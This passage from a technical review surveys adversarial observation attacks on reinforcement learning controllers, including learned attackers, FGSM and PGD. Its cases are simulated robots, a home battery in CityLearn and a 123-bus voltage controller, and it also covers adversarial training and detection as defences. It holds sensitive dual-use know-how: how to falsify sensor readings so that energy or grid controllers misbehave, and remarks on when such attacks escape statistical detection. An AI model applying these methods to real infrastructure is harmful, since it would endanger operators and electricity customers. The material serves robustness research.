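For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the total future reward that the policy can expect from state s under the worst possible attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

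V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The average covers the actions the policy might take on observing ŝ and the states that might then follow from s. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the equation to any initial guess for V converges to the correct values.

The worst perturbation depends on the future because V also appears on the right-hand side, where V(s′) is the value of s′ if the attacker keeps attacking. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, worth 10, 9 and 5 points if nobody interferes again. An attacker who forces the action the robot rates lowest sends it down the route worth 5. But the route worth 9 runs along a ledge, where one more false reading can tip the robot over and lose it 100 points. An attacker who plans ahead would choose that route, even though the first wrong turn loses the robot only one point.

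In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues call an attack "myopic" if it treats each time step separately. They prove that the common myopic attacks, including Huang and colleagues' method of suppressing the best action, miss the worst perturbations in some systems.

Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the harm. The reward lost under the worst attack is at most

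α × (the largest change in action probabilities), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest possible reward in one step)

Here the change in action probabilities is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two observations lead to identical behaviour and 1 if they never lead to the same action. The limit implies that a policy whose actions barely change is safe, but not that a policy whose actions change a lot will do badly. It is also very loose, because with γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the expected returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

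A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed an exactly optimal policy for a small grid containing a target and several traps. The policy was a plain table, so it had no input gradient for FGSM to follow. Yet an attacker who could shift the observed position by one square made the agent run into a trap repeatedly.

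Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, explain this kind of weakness with two bridges over a deep valley, a short, narrow one and a long, wide one. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the long one may be safer in fog. A policy trained only in clear weather will choose the short bridge, which is just as narrow even if the policy's network is made less sensitive to small changes.

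### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Solving the Bellman equation exactly is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements. But once the policy is fixed, the attacker's task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the policy is simply part of the environment. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to attack in this way:

1. The attacking network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation.
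2. A program clips the perturbation so that no feature changes by more than ε.
3. The policy acts on the false observation, and the system moves to its next state.
4. The attacker receives the negative of the policy's reward.
5. After many such steps, a standard learning algorithm updates the attacking network to increase its total reward.

This method does not need access to the policy's weights or gradients. It does need the true state, the reward and a lot of practice against the policy, which an intruder in a working plant is unlikely to get without a good simulator.

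The attacking network has to output one number for every input, which is manageable for 11 measurements but not for thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, splits the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how to change the policy's action. The actor, which needs no training, then searches for the perturbation within ε that moves the action as far as possible in that direction. The director has much less to learn than the original attacking network because its output is only as large as the policy's action. Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director and a perfect actor would find the worst attack.

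With discrete actions, the actor performs an ordinary targeted attack, which a sign step could approximate. But FGSM has no equivalent of the director, which chooses the action to target.

In the Atari game Pong, Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN with ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Random noise left the score at a perfect 21. The attacking network that perturbed pixels directly lowered it only to 20 after the same amount of training as PA-AD, which lowered it to −21, the worst possible. Suppressing the best action, the objective Huang and colleagues used with FGSM, lowered the score to −10, so myopic attacks can evidently do great harm when the input is an image.

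### Equal budgets on simulated robots

Both groups tested their attacks on the same four simulated robots, which have between one and four legs and earn reward mainly for moving forward. The table combines their results, averaged over 50 runs. The values of ε are on the scale of the normalised inputs. The critic, action-difference and Robust Sarsa attacks take many gradient steps at each time step, but none plans a sequence of perturbations.

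| Robot (inputs) | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (17) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (111) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

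On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic attack did no more damage than random noise. The learned attackers did the most damage on every robot. Zhang and colleagues found that Robust Sarsa typically made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, while their learned attacker made them run backwards, which explains the negative rewards. An attack that only pushes each action away from its usual value is not designed to produce a coordinated run in the wrong direction.

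Neither group measured single-step FGSM on these robots, so its effect can only be inferred. It would probably do less damage than the learned attackers, because it would search the permitted region less thoroughly than the repeated gradient attacks and be just as myopic.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar comparison with different policies for the same robots. The Walker2d policy earned a reward of 4,662 without an attack and 4,507 under the action-difference attack, a loss of 3%. At the same ε, PA-AD reduced the reward to 336, a loss of 93%. On Hopper, however, the simpler learned attacker did more damage than PA-AD, reducing the reward to 79 rather than 823. A tester who used only PA-AD would have overestimated the Hopper policy's reward under attack about tenfold.

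Perturbations can even increase the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained one Ant policy to keep its actions stable when its observations changed slightly. It earned a reward of 4,292 without an attack, 4,986 with random noise, 4,805 under the critic attack and 4,662 under the action-difference attack. Other attacks did harm the same policy. The learned attacker cut the reward to 2,511, and PA-AD cut it to −1,296.

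Training against strong attackers helps, but it can lower a policy's performance when there is no attack. After ordinary training, Li and colleagues' Ant policy scored 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst attack they tried. After training against the strongest attacker, it scored 1,648 under the worst attack but only 1,709 without one. They suggest that strong attackers create many poor solutions in which training gets stuck, and they got better results by adjusting the attacker's strength during training.

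Training a policy and an attacker in turn roughly doubles the number of training steps. Nakanishi and colleagues reduce this number in another way, by using the policy's critic to choose the attacks instead of training a separate attacker. They justify this by proving, for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, that the attacker's value function is the negative of the policy's own value function under attack. Because this critic's estimates already include the effects of later attacks, choosing a perturbation becomes a one-step problem again.

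### Systems that fast attacks did harm

Fast gradient attacks do not always need a learned planner to cause serious trouble. The energy manager of the electric delivery vehicle is a good counterexample. The vehicle runs on a battery, which a small engine can recharge on the road. A DQN reads seven numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1, including the distance travelled, the battery's charge and the vehicle's position. Every so often it lowers the expected trip length by 5 or 10 miles, raises it by 5 or 10 miles, or leaves it alone. The engine starts when the charge falls below

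100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance travelled / expected trip length)

up to a maximum of 60%. After 40 miles, an expected length of 50 miles gives a threshold of 28%, and 60 miles gives 40%. A single wrong action can therefore start the engine when the vehicle does not need it.

In a replay of 52 recorded delivery trips, FGSM and its L1 and L2 variants all lowered the average score more than random noise of the same size. On a 40-mile trip that required no fuel, an L2 attack with ε = 0.05 made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, FGSM with ε = 0.02 made the controller lower the expected trip length when it should have raised it to keep enough charge in the battery. An attacker without the network's weights did almost as well by estimating the gradient from 14 queries, two for each input. The scores are averages, so the attacks may not have made every trip worse.

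Feedback protects this controller less than it protects the heater. The expected trip length stays where the last action put it, so several wrong actions in the same direction add up. The controller also cannot use later observations to recover burned fuel. The reward function penalises time with less than 10% charge 60 times as heavily as time with the engine running, so an error that drains the battery reduces the reward far more than one that wastes fuel.

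Everett and colleagues attacked a simulated vehicle that must avoid another moving agent. The vehicle travels at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. They falsified only the other agent's two position coordinates, using one sign step towards the action that the vehicle's DQN rated worst. As ε rose, collisions increased sharply and the average reward fell.

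They used the same attack on CartPole, in which a controller with four inputs pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. A run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or after 200 steps. The controller lasted all 200 steps without an attack but only 105 on average with ε = 0.075. With random noise of up to 0.5, nearly seven times as large, it lasted 145 steps, so the direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal even with only four inputs.

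All three controllers choose from a short list of discrete actions, so a small change in the network's output can cause a large change in the action. In the collision and CartPole tests, the attack also aimed for the worst action rather than any different one. Each system operates close to a failure that the controller cannot reverse at the next observation, such as a collision, a fallen pole or an empty battery.

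A variation on the temperature example shows how much the system matters. Suppose the error grows by 40% per step without control, so that x′ = 1.4x + u, while the controller stays the same. Under attack, x′ = 0.9x − 0.5δ. The controller now removes only 10% of the error at each step, so a constant bias pushes x towards 5ε instead of ε. The attack that always enlarges the action still produces only a small oscillation, of about 0.26ε. A balanced pole is similarly unstable, because any tilt tends to grow.

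Narrow margins may matter more than discrete actions, since strong attacks also ruined the performance of the simulated robots, which have continuous actions. None of these experiments varied one property while keeping the others fixed, so it remains uncertain how much each one contributes.

### Using past readings against the attacker

Feedback also gives a controller information about the attack. In the original temperature example, suppose the controller knows ε and exactly how the room responds to its actions. When a reading is ε too high, the possible temperatures range from the actual one to 2ε above it. After the next action, the oscillating attack makes the reading ε too low, so the possible temperatures range from 2ε below the actual one up to the actual one. If the controller adjusts the first range for the effect of its action, only the actual temperature lies in both ranges.

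The constant bias produces the same range at every step, so comparing readings never narrows that range. This makes the constant bias harder to uncover than the less harmful attack.

On the grid, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy that remembered its past observations and actions, and it earned close to the maximum reward against the same attacker. Computing such policies exactly is practical only for small problems, so for the robots they used networks with memory. These networks tended to be more robust after training against a learned attacker, but memory without that training did not reliably help.

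In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested a method that keeps a list of possible true states. At each step, it removes the states that the latest observation rules out and works out where the remaining ones could lead. It then chooses the action whose worst result over those states is best. The original version also uses this worst-case reasoning during training, so the researchers tested the trained value functions with and without the worst-case rule for choosing actions, to find out whether the protection comes from the training or the rule.

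On two grid tasks and CartPole, most of the protection came from applying the rule while the controller was running. Training under attack but choosing actions in the ordinary way worked about as well as ordinary training. The controller therefore has to do the extra computation at every step. On the grid with discrete squares, the rule also made it too cautious when there was no attacker, because the list of possible states rarely shrank to one. Everett and colleagues' worst-case defence can also be too cautious. It restored CartPole's full 200 steps at ε = 0.075, but in the collision task a very large allowance for error made the vehicle move away from the other agent and never reach its goal.

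## Measurements on a battery controller and a voltage controller

Two simulation studies, one of a home battery and one of an electricity network, measured how attacks changed a controller's decisions and what then happened to the system. Most of the battery tests used attacks stronger than FGSM, and one used FGSM. The network study compared FGSM with PGD.

### A simulated year with one battery

Broda-Milian and colleagues ran their experiments in CityLearn, a simulator of buildings connected to an electricity grid. Users choose the buildings, the devices to control and the observations that the controller receives (*CityLearn v2*, 2024). *The ART of CityLearn*, a thesis by Broda-Milian (2024), describes the same experiments in more detail.

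Each controller runs one building's battery for a simulated year, choosing one action an hour. The simulation uses weather and electricity use recorded in California. The main controller, trained with PPO, picks one of 20 actions, ranging from discharging the battery's full capacity to charging it by the same amount. Another controller, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), can choose any value in that range.

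The study reports three main measures, each divided by its value for the same building with no battery or controller:

- Electricity consumption adds up the power that the building draws from the grid, with no credit for power it sends back.
- The daily peak is the highest hourly consumption of each day, averaged over the year.
- Ramping adds up the changes in net consumption from one hour to the next.

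The table gives the results for the controller with 20 actions.

| Attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Auto-conjugate gradient, untargeted | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Brendel–Bethge, untargeted | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Brendel–Bethge, targeted | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

Both methods search much more extensively than FGSM. The auto-conjugate gradient attack takes hundreds of gradient steps from many random starting points within an L-infinity limit. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an input that already produces a different action, then moves along the decision boundary to find the smallest perturbation that changes the action.

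The untargeted attacks changed 99% and 100% of the actions, but moved them only two or three places on average. They swapped charging for discharging, or the reverse, in only 6.4% and 7.5% of hours. Neighbouring actions differ by about a tenth of the battery's capacity, so a typical error was 20–30% of capacity for one hour. The altered actions also tended to swing above and below the originals, so some errors cancelled out.

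The damage looks larger relative to the controller's benefits. Without an attack, the controller cuts electricity consumption by 12%. The untargeted attacks reduced that saving to 9% and 7%, and the Brendel–Bethge attack also eliminated the reduction in daily peaks.

These results are only indirect evidence about FGSM. With the same loss and ε, FGSM would probably change fewer actions and do less harm. However, the attacks searched for any different action, not for high consumption, so a weaker search could happen to find a more harmful one.

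Broda-Milian also tested whether timing mattered, as it had in Kos and Song's attack on Pong. Attacking the half of the hours with the highest estimated value did no more harm than attacking a random half. One badly timed move loses a point in Pong, but no single hour is that critical in the simulated grid because its capacity is unlimited.

### Aiming for the worst action

For the targeted attack, the researchers trained another PPO network to choose whichever action would reduce the controller's reward most over time. They then used the Brendel–Bethge method to find false readings that would make the controller take that action. The attack succeeded every hour, and consumption more than tripled.

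The harmful policy alternates between large charges and large discharges. Because the consumption measure does not subtract exports, power stored in the battery in one hour and exported to the grid in the next still counts as consumption. This probably explains much of the increase. *MERLIN* (2023), another study based on CityLearn, used a backup controller that never lets the battery discharge more than the building needs. A similar rule would probably block much of this attack, regardless of the neural network's output.

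The targeted attack needed large perturbations. The largest change to any input averaged 29% of that input's range and sometimes reached 80%, while the average for the untargeted attack was 2.7%. The reported temperature was wrong by several degrees every hour, which an operator could easily notice.

Even with ε = 0.7, the auto-conjugate gradient attack produced the target action in only about a quarter of the hours and did less harm than its untargeted version. A single FGSM step towards the same targets would be unlikely to do better.

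### Reversing charge and discharge

Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed a loss between these two extremes, which is satisfied by any action that switches the battery from charging to discharging or the reverse. For the controller with 20 actions, the loss treats the highest score among the charging actions and the highest among the discharging actions as the only two outputs. For a controller with a single continuous output y, it uses y and −y as the two scores.

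They tested this loss using PGD with 100 steps and ε = 0.05. For most inputs, that ε is a modest change, such as 1.3 °C in outdoor temperature, 5 percentage points of battery charge or 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Controller | What the loss rewards | Electricity consumption | Daily peak | Ramping | Hours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 actions (PPO) | any different action | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
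| 20 actions (PPO) | reversal | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |
| Continuous (SAC) | distance from the original action | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| Continuous (SAC) | reversal | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |

For the controller with 20 actions, changing only the loss raised the increase in consumption from 0.01 to 0.08.

The distance result for the continuous controller is harder to interpret because distance losses have zero gradient at the clean observation, where the published algorithm starts, so the algorithm should never have moved from it. It evidently did move, perhaps because rounding errors were enough to give the gradient a sign. The reversal loss does not have this problem.

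Even the reversal loss measures harm imperfectly. The auto-conjugate gradient attack usually maximises a loss better than PGD, but with the reversal loss it did less damage to both controllers. Both attacks reversed more than 90% of the continuous controller's decisions, but PGD pushed many actions close to full charge, while the auto-conjugate gradient attack left most of them near zero.

### Discrete and continuous actions

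The controllers in that comparison differ in their training algorithm as well as in their actions. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained a continuous controller with PPO. They attacked all three controllers with the reversal loss and a smaller perturbation budget. The table gives the increase in each measure.

| Measure | 20 actions (PPO) | Continuous (PPO) | Continuous (SAC) |
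|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peak | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

Consumption rose about four times as much for the continuous PPO controller as for the one with 20 actions. Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that discrete actions made the controller more robust. However, the continuous PPO controller also needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function, which may explain part of the gap. Ramping also hardly differed between the three controllers.

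The actions here are finely graded, so moving to the next one changes little. That is why this result seems to conflict with the idea that discrete actions magnify small changes in a policy's output. Broda-Milian expects a different result for equipment that is either on or off, such as a water heater, where every changed action switches the whole load.

### FGSM on an imitation of the controller

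In the study's only direct test of FGSM, the attacker did not have the controller's weights. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a network to imitate the controller, using a year's record of its observations and actions. They used this network to compute FGSM perturbations, then fed the altered observations to the real controller.

With the reversal loss, electricity consumption rose with ε:

- At ε = 0.05, consumption for the controller with 20 actions rose by 0.03, to about 0.91. This matches the untargeted auto-conjugate gradient attack, which used the controller's own weights.
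- At about ε = 0.13, consumption reached the level of a building with no controller, so the attack had cancelled the whole saving.
- The continuous controllers reached that level sooner, at about 0.06 for SAC and 0.05 for PPO. (The paper prints "discrete PPO" beside the last figure, but the context makes clear that it means the continuous one.)

FGSM raised consumption less without the reversal loss. Random noise had no significant effect on consumption at any size tested, up to ε = 0.2. It also needed almost ten times the ε to change as many actions as FGSM did.

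That factor is higher than the 5.6 predicted by the linear argument for 31 inputs when the noise on each input is randomly +ε or −ε. If the noise is instead drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the predicted factor is √93, or about 9.6.

Many-step attacks computed on the imitation harmed the real controller less than FGSM did, probably because they fit the imitation too closely. Kurakin and colleagues suggested the same explanation for image classifiers.

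An ε of 0.13 is large in physical terms. It can shift the outdoor temperature by 3.5 °C, the battery's charge by 13 percentage points and the electricity price by 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. FGSM would probably achieve the same effect with a smaller ε if it used the controller's own gradient, but the researchers did not report results for that case.

They also tested a controller trained against a learned attacker. Under FGSM with the reversal loss, its electricity consumption rose less than half as much as the ordinary controller's. But it used more electricity than the ordinary controller both without an attack and under the untargeted auto-conjugate gradient attack.

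### Faulty scaling and inconsistent readings

CityLearn should have scaled every input to run from 0 to 1, but a fault left solar generation with a maximum of 0.004. A uniform ε of 0.05 therefore let an attacker change that input by 12.5 times its real maximum. Net electricity consumption, which depends on solar generation, had a similar fault, so the perturbation could exceed the real reading there too.

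Some attacks also produced impossible readings, such as negative sunlight. When the researchers kept every input between 0 and 1, the attack's effect on the continuous SAC controller fell by more than a third. This made more difference than protecting or rescaling the two faulty inputs. The algorithm published for the PGD tests at ε = 0.05 has no such limit, so those results probably overstate what an attacker could do with valid readings.

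The altered data also changed more from hour to hour than normal data. In one attack with a small budget, the average hourly change was about 1.5 times its normal size for temperature, carbon intensity and net consumption, but only 1.09 times for sunlight. A statistical test detected this attack from the hourly changes, but not from the readings themselves. When FGSM's changes were large enough to cancel the controller's savings, the test could detect them from the readings alone.

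The controller's forecast inputs can also be checked against later readings. An attack might raise the morning forecast of the noon temperature and then lower the noon reading, making the forecast error appear up to 2ε larger than usual.

The statistical test compared a whole year of altered data with the true originals, which an operator would not have during an attack. It shows that the altered data contain a detectable pattern, but a monitor might not find that pattern before the attack causes damage.

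The study covers one building, and electricity prices in the simulator do not respond to demand. CityLearn also does not model the wider grid, so the results cannot show whether attacking many buildings at once would cause a blackout.

### Voltage control on a 123-bus network

A power network can fail its customers even when energy use barely changes, because voltages must stay close to their intended level. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked a controller for a simulated network with 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. The controller is a double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. Every hour, it sets voltage regulators, capacitors, batteries and the inverters of 20 solar installations.

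The controller reads the voltage at every bus, the batteries' charge and the previous device settings. The attacker could change only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1 on a scale where the nominal voltage is 1. Chung and Zhang call this limit δ, but it is ε in the notation used here. Voltages should stay between 0.95 and 1.05, so the attack could make a bus at one end of this range appear to be at the other.

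FGSM and PGD were both meant to make the controller choose the action with the lowest Q-value. PGD took 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random start. The table gives the results over 50 simulated days for a controller trained without attacks.

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average fall in Q-value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
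| Violations per hour | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
| Altered readings at the limit | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

By reward, FGSM was the more damaging attack. By the number of voltages outside the permitted band, PGD was much worse.

### Why reward and violations disagree

The violation count treats every voltage outside the band equally, however far outside it is. The reward also covers other costs. It follows a formula from the simulator described by Fan, Lee and Wang (2021), in *PowerGym*, which subtracts three kinds of penalty:

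- The voltage penalty adds up how far each bus's voltage lies outside the band.
- The control penalty covers switching capacitors, moving regulators and discharging batteries.
- The power-loss penalty is proportional to the share of power lost in the network.

An attack can cause fewer violations and still incur a larger voltage penalty. Ten buses that are each 0.001 outside the band count as ten violations but lower the reward by only 0.01, while two buses that are each 0.02 outside count as two violations and lower it by 0.04.

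The control penalty can be much larger. With Fan and colleagues' weights for this network, moving one regulator from one end of its range to the other adds a penalty of 0.97, the same as 97 buses each being 0.01 outside the band.

The reward probably fell under FGSM mainly because of switching, battery use and power losses, rather than voltage violations. Chung and Zhang do not report the first three separately for this controller, so this is an inference from the size of the fall and the number of violations. FGSM lowered the reward by 16.23 per day and caused 60 violations per day. If the voltage penalty explained the whole fall, each violation would have to be about 0.27 outside the band on average, which means a voltage below 0.68 or above 1.32. Fan and colleagues give the usual range as 0.8 to 1.2.

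Chung and Zhang attribute the disagreement to PGD's more thorough search. They suggest that PGD finds perturbations that lower the Q-value more, which steers the controller towards actions that produce unsafe voltages. This could explain why PGD caused more violations, but not why it reduced the reward less.

They also write that PGD's perturbations were less than half as large as FGSM's, but the reported percentages do not establish this. The figures of 92.1% and 43.9% are the shares of readings changed by the maximum amount, so a change of 0.099 would not count. If PGD's other changes averaged half the limit, its average perturbation would be 72% of the limit.

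PGD lowered the Q-values, which predict future reward, twice as much as FGSM did, but it lowered the actual reward less. PGD optimised its loss better than FGSM, but this did not make it more harmful to the reward that the controller was trained to maximise.

The study did not test random noise of the same size. Errors of up to 10% in every voltage reading might do considerable harm whatever their direction, so it is unclear how much of the damage depended on the gradient. The tests used variations on only three daily patterns of electricity demand, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between days or training runs. The study also assumes that an attacker knows the controller's weights and can falsify every voltage reading without triggering a consistency check.

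### Training the voltage controller against each attack

Chung and Zhang also trained one controller on FGSM perturbations and another on PGD perturbations. The attacks began after the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, and each then had a 50% chance of being applied. Chung and Zhang tested both controllers against both attacks after training.

| Trained on | Reward with no attack | Attack in the test | Reward under attack | Voltage violations | Switches per hour |
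|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −6.88 | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | PGD | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| PGD | −6.73 | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
| PGD | −6.73 | PGD | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

Training on FGSM reduced the violations under PGD from 5,437 to 257, and training on PGD reduced them to zero. Image classifiers trained on FGSM, by contrast, can lose almost all their resistance to PGD.

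These results also support the explanation for the mismatch between reward and violations. The PGD-trained controller had no voltage violations under either attack, but its reward was 0.67 lower under FGSM than under PGD. Since neither test incurred a voltage penalty, the difference must come from the other terms in the reward. Consistent with this, the controller made about 40% more switches per hour under FGSM.

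Both trained controllers also earned slightly more reward than the original when there was no attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that the perturbations exposed them to a wider range of situations during training. But the improvements are only 0.23 and 0.38, and could be due to chance if each figure comes from a single training run.

Both attacks in these tests use the same loss and look only one step ahead. The trained controllers might still be vulnerable to a different loss, or to a learned attacker that plans over the whole day.
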